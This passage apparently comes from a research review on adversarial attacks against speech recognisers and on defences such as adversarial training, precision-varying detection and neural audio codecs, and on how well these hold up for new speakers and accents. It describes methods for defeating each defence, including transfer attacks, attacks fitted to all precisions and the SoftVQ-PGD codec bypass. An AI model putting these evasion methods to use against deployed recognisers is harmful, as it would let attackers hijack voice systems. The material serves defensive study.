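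Changing the attack method made less difference than changing the source. Adding random changes to the audio at each step, a common way to improve transfer, raised WER for Polish Whisper medium from 24.2% to 26.0%. Using six versions of the surrogate at once raised it from 44.1% to 46.4% but took about 12 times as much computation.

### Were the test speakers new?

Nafez and colleagues used Common Voice's own training, development and test sets and don't discuss speakers. In *How to split data on the basis of speakers?*, a question on Mozilla's forum, agarwalaashish20 quotes the paper that introduced Common Voice as stating that each speaker's recordings appear in only one set. According to another thread, *Speaker ID split between train/test/dev*, CorporaCreator, the program that makes the sets, keeps speakers from appearing in more than one.

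The experimenters drew about 30 hours at random from the training set and about 4 from the test set. The two sets still had no speakers in common, because removing recordings can't introduce a shared speaker. The Portuguese training set had only 26.5 hours, so they added part of the development set, which also shares no speakers with the test set. The defence was therefore tested on new speakers, provided that Common Voice identifies speakers correctly.

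Common Voice's speaker IDs aren't perfect. *TidyVoice* (2026) used a speaker-verification network to check 4,907 IDs with recordings in more than one language and found that 433, about 9%, probably belonged to different people in different languages. Shared IDs do no harm here, because all recordings under one ID go into the same set. It would matter if one person had two IDs, since they could end up in both training and test. Some people in Common Voice do have more than one ID, but probably too few to explain results this large.

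Some test speakers may also be new to the defence but not to the public models. According to a reply to PKlumpp's question in *Data distribution among sets*, Mozilla's sets vary from one release to the next, so the training data of a public model built on an earlier release may include people who are now in the test set. This is plausible because one of the public wav2vec 2.0 models that Olivier and colleagues attacked was trained on Common Voice.

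The split does make the test demanding in one respect. According to Common Voice's *Releases* page for CorporaCreator, people who recorded a lot tend to go into the training set, from which the defence learns, and people who recorded little into the development and test sets.

Two further experiments suggest that the defence needs few training voices. The Finnish and Vietnamese training sets had only about 2.5 and 2.3 hours of speech, which Nafez and colleagues expanded fourfold by adding altered copies of the recordings. With TransferBreaker, the attack raised Whisper medium's WER from 17.6% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 22.1% to 34.6% in Vietnamese. These increases of 8.4 and 12.5 points are similar to the 12.2 points in Polish, where the defence was trained on more than ten times as much original speech. Nafez and colleagues don't give the number of speakers, but so little audio can't include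 many voices at any length.

### A new attack source or a new voice

These results allow a rough comparison of how poorly a defence generalises to new speakers and to a new attack source. For Polish Whisper medium with TransferBreaker, the public-model attack raised WER by 12.2 points on new speakers. There is no matching figure for speakers in the training data, but even if the attack did not raise their WER, the speakers being new could account for at most 12.2 points. Switching to a surrogate attack, with the same test speakers, added 19.9 points. For Base-AFT alone, the corresponding figures are at most 11.4 points for new speakers and 35.2 for the new attack source.

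So a change in where the attack comes from weakens this defence more than a change of speaker does, as long as the new speakers' accents are in the training data. Żelasko and colleagues warned in 2021 that adversarial training can fail against kinds of attack not used in training. Further changes to the attack might weaken the defence even more. Nafez and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks, and the attack on speech features in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* is meant to get past defences built around waveform perturbations.

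There is no such limit on the possible loss for new accents. Testing three languages doesn't provide one, because languages such as Polish and Arabic differ in vocabulary, grammar and spelling as well as in sound, and each private model was trained and tested in a single language. The experiment was in effect repeated three times under similar conditions, which shows that the method works in several languages but not that a defence trained on one way of speaking protects another.

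No accent was held out within a language either, and there are no results for individual accents, so the average could hide a serious failure on one of them. For example, if a tenth of the words in the Polish test came from speakers with an unfamiliar accent whose WER under attack was 80%, and everyone else's was 18.0%, the overall WER would still be 24.2%. This is worth checking because adversarial training was associated with larger accent differences on single words in Richards and colleagues' early results.

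Such a check should hold out speakers and whole accents separately, as Sullivan and colleagues did on clean speech. Portuguese would suit this design because Brazilian and European speakers pronounce it very differently. An engineer could train TransferBreaker once on Brazilian speech alone and once on a mix of Brazilian and European speech, then attack speech from the same new European speakers each time. If both training sets were the same size, any extra harm after Brazilian-only training would come from the missing accent.

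## Defences that alter the audio or the computation at recognition time

An engineer can also defend a recogniser without retraining it, by changing how it does its arithmetic or by processing each recording before transcription. Adversarial training may fit the voices it was trained on. Defences without such training might treat new speakers and accents like familiar ones, although some rely on a threshold or an audio compressor that has been fitted to particular speech.

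### Rounding the numbers differently

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) runs a recogniser's calculations in three number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three. BF16 also uses 16 bits but is less precise than FP16, because it uses more of them to represent a wider range of sizes. One third becomes 0.33333334 in FP32, 0.33325 in FP16 and 0.33398 in BF16. Over a whole network, these rounding differences slightly change the probability of every possible word.

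Ordinary speech is usually still transcribed correctly after a change in rounding, because the right word is far more probable than the alternatives. A targeted attack tends to leave a smaller margin. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Pizarro and colleagues use, tries to find the smallest perturbation that still produces the attacker's phrase, so it tends to stop when that phrase is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. A change in rounding can then change the transcript. Pizarro and colleagues don't measure these margins, but the explanation fits their results.

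They use the effect in two ways. One is to draw the precision at random for each recording, so that the attacker can't know which to prepare for. The other is to transcribe the recording at all K precisions and measure how much the transcripts disagree:

D(x) = 2 / ( K(K − 1) ) · Σ WER( f_i(x), f_j(x) ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here f_i(x) is the transcript at precision i. If two of the three transcripts are "open the front door" and the other is "open the front floor", the pairwise WERs are 0%, 25% and 25%, and D is 16.7%. The system flags a recording as an attack if its D is far from the values for genuine speech.

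### How well changing the precision works

Pizarro and colleagues trained four kinds of model in English and two in German, each separately at all three precisions. They attacked 100 recordings per language. In English they also used a psychoacoustic attack, which reshapes the perturbation to hide it beneath audible sounds. The table shows how often the models still output the attacker's exact phrase when the precision was random, averaged over the three training precisions. The last column gives the detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5.

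| Model | Carlini–Wagner, English | Psychoacoustic, English | Carlini–Wagner, German | AUROC, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC (wav2vec 2.0) | 61% | 54% | 55% | 0.91–0.95 |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 43% | 41% | 48% | 0.91–0.98 |
| Transformer | 60% | 87% | – | 0.75–0.78 |
| Whisper | 59% | 69% | – | 0.77–0.86 |

The results are similar for the two languages and differ more between models. One draw in three matches the precision the attacker used, where the attack nearly always works, so the attack's success rate can hardly fall below 33%. The rate for the recurrent model is close to that minimum. But an attacker who can play the same recording five times has about an 87% chance of matching the precision at least once.

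An attack that fails to produce the exact phrase may still be only one word off. The CTC models' average WER against the attacker's phrase was 11% to 13%, so they still transcribed most of the attacker's words. As in *Hear No Evil*, there are no figures for how many of the speaker's own words the recogniser got right under attack.

An untargeted attack does not have to produce a particular phrase, and it can change the transcript so much that rounding no longer matters. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes a defence called PVP Vote, presumably a vote among the transcripts produced at different precisions. It reduced Whisper small's WER on LibriSpeech under PGD from 61.1% to 45.6%. Against VMI-FGSM, a relative of PGD designed to transfer better, it reduced WER only from 78.8% to 78.3%.

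On clean speech, random precision changed the WER of the English CTC, Transformer and Whisper models by no more than 0.02 points. The exception was the recurrent model trained in FP16. Its WER on the easier LibriSpeech test set rose from 2.9% to 3.8% with random precision, and to 5.8% when it always ran in BF16. Pizarro and colleagues' statement that changing the format doesn't degrade accuracy is therefore too general.

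The method usually detected attacks less well than *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023), which measures the recogniser's uncertainty at each step, mainly by the entropy −Σ p · log p of its probabilities p for the possible tokens. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. On the same English models, DistriBlock's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99. Unlike comparing transcripts, DistriBlock needs access to the token probabilities.

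Neither detector stops an attacker who knows about it. When Pizarro and colleagues fitted each perturbation to all three precisions at once, every attack produced its exact phrase. In tests on the German CTC models, the precision detector's AUROC fell to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than guessing. The perturbation was hardly louder than before, at 17 to 19 dB below the speech, averaged over short stretches. Combining the two detectors made an informed attack harder. One combination forced the attacker to use a perturbation about as loud as the speech, at between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, but it still detected the attack no better than guessing. A person in the room would notice noise that loud, but this doesn't protect a device when nobody is nearby.

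### Compressing and rebuilding the audio

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds the sound from it. If the code is too short to preserve the perturbation, the rebuilt recording may contain the speech without the attack. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested this with the public codecs EnCodec, DAC and Mimi.

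All three use residual vector quantisation. The encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a codebook (a fixed list of vectors) supplies the nearest match to each one. A second codebook then matches whatever the first left over, and so on:

r₁ = E(x), q_k = the codeword nearest to r_k, r_{k+1} = r_k − q_k

The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the q's. To simplify, suppose the encoder produces a single number instead of a vector, 6.2 for the clean recording and 6.5 for the attacked one. If the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, both values become 5, leaving 1.2 and 1.5. If the second contains −1, 0 and 1, both leftovers become 1, so the codec rebuilds 6 in each case and removes the perturbation. A third codebook containing −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would bring the perturbation back, because the remaining 0.2 and 0.5 would become 0 and 0.5, and the codec would rebuild 6 for the clean recording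 and 6.5 for the attacked one.

A codec with too few codebooks discards parts of the speech, and one with too many keeps the perturbation. Prescott and colleagues found the lowest WER with an intermediate number of codebooks when the attack was PGD computed on the recogniser alone.

The table compares codecs at about 4.5 kilobits per second, except for MP3, whose minimum is 8. The recordings come from LibriSpeech, and the perturbation limit is a fraction of each recording's peak. The attacker ignores the codec in the first two columns and tries to allow for it in the last two.

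| Processing | Whisper base, PGD at 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, PGD at 0.001 | Whisper base, informed attack at 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, informed attack at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

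The neural codecs did much better than MP3 and Opus, which made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it did with no defence. Prescott and colleagues show WER on unattacked speech only in a graph, but the table implies a rough limit on how much the codecs raise it. Without a codec, clean WER was 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. With one, the lowest WERs under attack were 1.2 to 1.9 points higher. At these settings, the codecs therefore probably add less than 2 points to WER on clean audiobooks, unless the attacks somehow helped the recognisers.

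Whisper's results in the last two columns look too good. The attacker who knew about the codec was allowed five times the perturbation, yet did less harm through the neural codecs than the attacker who ignored the codec, which suggests that the attack was poor. A small change in the audio usually leaves the nearest codeword unchanged, so the codec gives no useful gradient. The informed attacker used a common workaround that computes the gradient as if the codec returned its input untouched, and averaged it over eight slightly noisy copies.

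Prescott and colleagues therefore wrote a better attack, SoftVQ-PGD. While computing the perturbation, it replaces the nearest codeword with a blend of all the codewords e_j, weighted by

w_j = exp( −‖r − e_j‖² / τ ) / Σ_l exp( −‖r − e_l‖² / τ )

The blend shifts gradually as the audio changes, so it has a gradient. Lowering τ during the attack makes the blend more like a single codeword, and the final test uses the real codec. This attack raised WER considerably at the small and intermediate settings that had looked safest, and mostly erased the advantage of the best setting. WER usually fell or levelled off with more codebooks, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for τ throughout, so a better-tuned attack might raise WER further.

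The chosen recordings are spread roughly evenly over LibriSpeech's test readers, so that a few readers don't dominate the average. wav2vec 2.0 had not been trained on any of these readers, but the results are not broken down by speaker or accent.

### When the attack rebuilds the speech

The defences so far assume that the attacker adds a faint signal to a recording. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* instead changes a description of the speech and resynthesises the audio from it, so there is no separate added signal for a filter to remove. Resynthesis alone does little damage in English. Without the part of the attack that misleads the recogniser, WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for clean recordings. People could still understand the attacked English recordings, which ten volunteers transcribed with a WER of 5.47%.

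The study also tested Whisper small on Mandarin speech from the AISHELL-1 collection. It reports character error rate (CER) rather than WER because written Chinese has no spaces between words. The adversarial-training column covers four versions of that defence. The low-pass filter removes high frequencies, WaveGuard transforms the audio, and AudioPure cleans it with a generative model.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
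|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 5.2–5.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 27.7% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 69.0% | 14.9–17.4% | 26.3% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 64.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 80.4% | 31.3–40.4% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 43.7% | 79.8% |
| Muting sound | 94.5% | 5.4–6.1% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 75.2% |
| Resynthesised speech | 72.3% | 65.5–66.6% | 72.1% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

Adversarial training worked well against PGD and almost perfectly against the muting sound, but it barely reduced the harm from resynthesised speech, and the filters and PVP Vote did no better. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* doesn't test neural codecs, but they would probably do badly too, because they are built to reproduce speech and the attacked audio is speech-like.

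Some of the Mandarin figures are hard to believe. AudioPure's CER was 27.7% on clean speech but 6.0% when the muting sound came first, and the filter and WaveGuard also did better with the muting sound than without it. An attack can't plausibly make a defended system more accurate, so these clean figures are a poor guide to how much the processing reduces accuracy. There is also no Mandarin figure for resynthesis alone, which could do more damage than in English because pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin. These problems don't affect the finding that adversarial training failed, because it failed in English too, where the defended models had a WER of 67% to 71%.

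### New speakers, mostly northern accents

The experimenters trained the defended models on AISHELL-1's training set and the attacker's model on its development set, so this training included none of the test speakers. *AISHELL-1* (Bu, Du and colleagues, 2017) reports 340 speakers for training, 40 for development and 20 for testing, with no overlap. Whisper's original training data may still have included the test speakers.

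Under PGD, adversarial training kept the rise in CER on these new speakers to between 9 and 12 points, compared with 63 points without a defence. Resynthesised speech raised CER by about 60 points on the same speakers and models. As with TransferBreaker, a new kind of attack weakened the defence far more than new voices did.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* held out no accent for testing and reports no results by speaker or accent. Of AISHELL-1's 400 speakers, 333 had northern accents, 38 had southern ones, 18 came from the Guangdong, Guangxi and Fujian area, and 11 had other accents. The published numbers cover only the whole collection, but if the test set has the same proportions, about 17 of its 20 speakers have northern accents and one comes from the Guangdong area. Bu and colleagues removed recordings with obvious mispronunciations, which may have excluded some of the strongest accents.

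A different split of AISHELL-1 could be used to test unseen accents. An experimenter could train the defence on northern speakers alone, then attack recordings from other northern speakers and from the 18 Guangdong-area speakers. The corpus has about 26 minutes of speech per person, so the Guangdong-area group provides nearly eight hours, but from only 18 people.

### How a detection threshold could penalise an accent

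Pizarro and colleagues fitted their English detector to 200 genuine recordings from LibriSpeech and their German detector to 100 from Common Voice. They tested on different recordings, but LibriSpeech's easier test set has only 40 speakers, so the English recordings used for fitting and testing almost certainly share speakers. They don't report results by speaker or accent, so what follows is inference.

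A threshold on D could make the system refuse genuine short commands. In their results for one CTC model, D averaged 0.17 percentage points on genuine recordings, with a standard deviation of 1.75, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be about 5.4. If one word in a five-word command comes out differently at one precision, D is 13.3 and the system refuses the command. The same change in a twenty-word audiobook sentence gives a D of 3.3, and the recording passes.

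An unfamiliar accent could make such changes more frequent. The *ACES* results suggested that recognisers get many words in unfamiliar accents right by only a narrow margin, and a rounding difference is most likely to change those words. The defence would then refuse the speaker because the recogniser was unsure, even though there was no attack.

DistriBlock could have the same problem, since it treats uncertainty as a sign of attack. In the *DistriBlock* experiments, its average AUROC fell from 99% to 97% when the genuine recordings were noisy, so harder speech looks somewhat more like an attack. Even a small shift in scores can cause many more refusals. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and the engineer sets the threshold to refuse 1% of familiar speech. If an accent's average score is one standard deviation higher, the system refuses about 9% of recordings in that accent.

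Research on model compression offers some indirect evidence about rounding. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, reduced Whisper's parameters from 16 bits to 4 and measured WER by accent on Common Voice. With one method, Whisper tiny's WER rose by 5.5 points for Canadian speakers and 13.2 points for African speakers. On Whisper base, the rises were nearly equal (2.7 and 2.9 points). On Whisper large-v3, the only statistically significant change was 0.7 points for speakers from England. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) found that compressing Whisper did more harm in languages with little training data but left the gaps between genders and age groups unchanged.

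Pizarro and colleagues' defence switches between FP32, FP16 and BF16, a much smaller change in precision than rounding to 4 bits, so it should affect accuracy far less. But their detector responds to any disagreement between transcripts, even if all have the same number of errors. Refusals can therefore rise while average WER stays the same.

An experimenter could measure this by setting the threshold on familiar accents and counting wrongful refusals by accent, which Richards and colleagues' refusal tests did not do. The experiment should compare new speakers with familiar accents to new speakers with unfamiliar ones, using sentences of similar length. Attacking the same recordings would then show whether the detector also misses more attacks on one group than the other.

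### How a codec could penalise an accent

A codec's codebooks are learned from recordings, so its codewords may fit common pronunciations more closely than rare ones. Rebuilding an unfamiliar vowel from codewords learned on other vowels could make the word resemble a different one. For defences, this is also an inference, but codecs have been measured on accented speech without an attack.

Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, passed African-accented English conversations through seven codecs and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. WER was 17.3% without a codec, 28% to 30% with DAC and 29% to 37% with EnCodec. The EnCodec setting in Prescott and colleagues' table lies between the two lowest tested here, 3 and 6 kilobits per second, which gave WERs of 37.3% and 32.5%. Both are at least 15 points higher than without a codec, compared with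 an increase of less than 2 points on audiobooks.

Accent may explain only part of the difference, because conversation is harder to compress than read speech and Okocha and Grant had no conversations in a familiar accent for comparison. They also report two different WERs for DAC at 8 kilobits per second, 29.7% in the main results and 21.2% in a later experiment, although both used the same recogniser and list 49 files from the same collection. Compression at that setting therefore raises WER by either 12 or 4 percentage points, depending on which figure is used.

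The later experiment gives a better reason to suspect the codec's training data. Okocha and Grant adapted DAC to about 35 hours of African-accented speech, changing roughly 1% of its parameters and leaving Whisper unchanged. WER fell from 21.2% to 17.8%, close to the 17.3% without a codec. Adapting another copy to the same amount of US speech would show how much of the improvement came from the accent rather than from extra training.

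Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) report more reassuring results in *CodecMOS-Accent*. They used codecs to rebuild recordings of sentences read by 32 speakers with ten accents of English. With Mimi at 4.4 kilobits per second, the setting in Prescott and colleagues' table, Whisper large-v3's WER was 1.7%, compared with 1.9% on the original recordings. But the accents were from places such as Scotland, Canada and South Africa, and did not include Indian or Malaysian English. They also report WER for each codec but not for each accent.

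Prabhu and colleagues' split of Common Voice would let an experimenter separate a codec's effect on new accents from its effect on new speakers. The experimenter would measure how much the codec raises clean WER for each group, then subtract the rise for new speakers with familiar accents from the rise for new accents.

A positive result would mean that the codec causes more word errors for speakers with new accents than for other speakers, even without an attack. Repeating the measurement under a SoftVQ-PGD attack at a fixed SNR would show whether the codec also protects them less.
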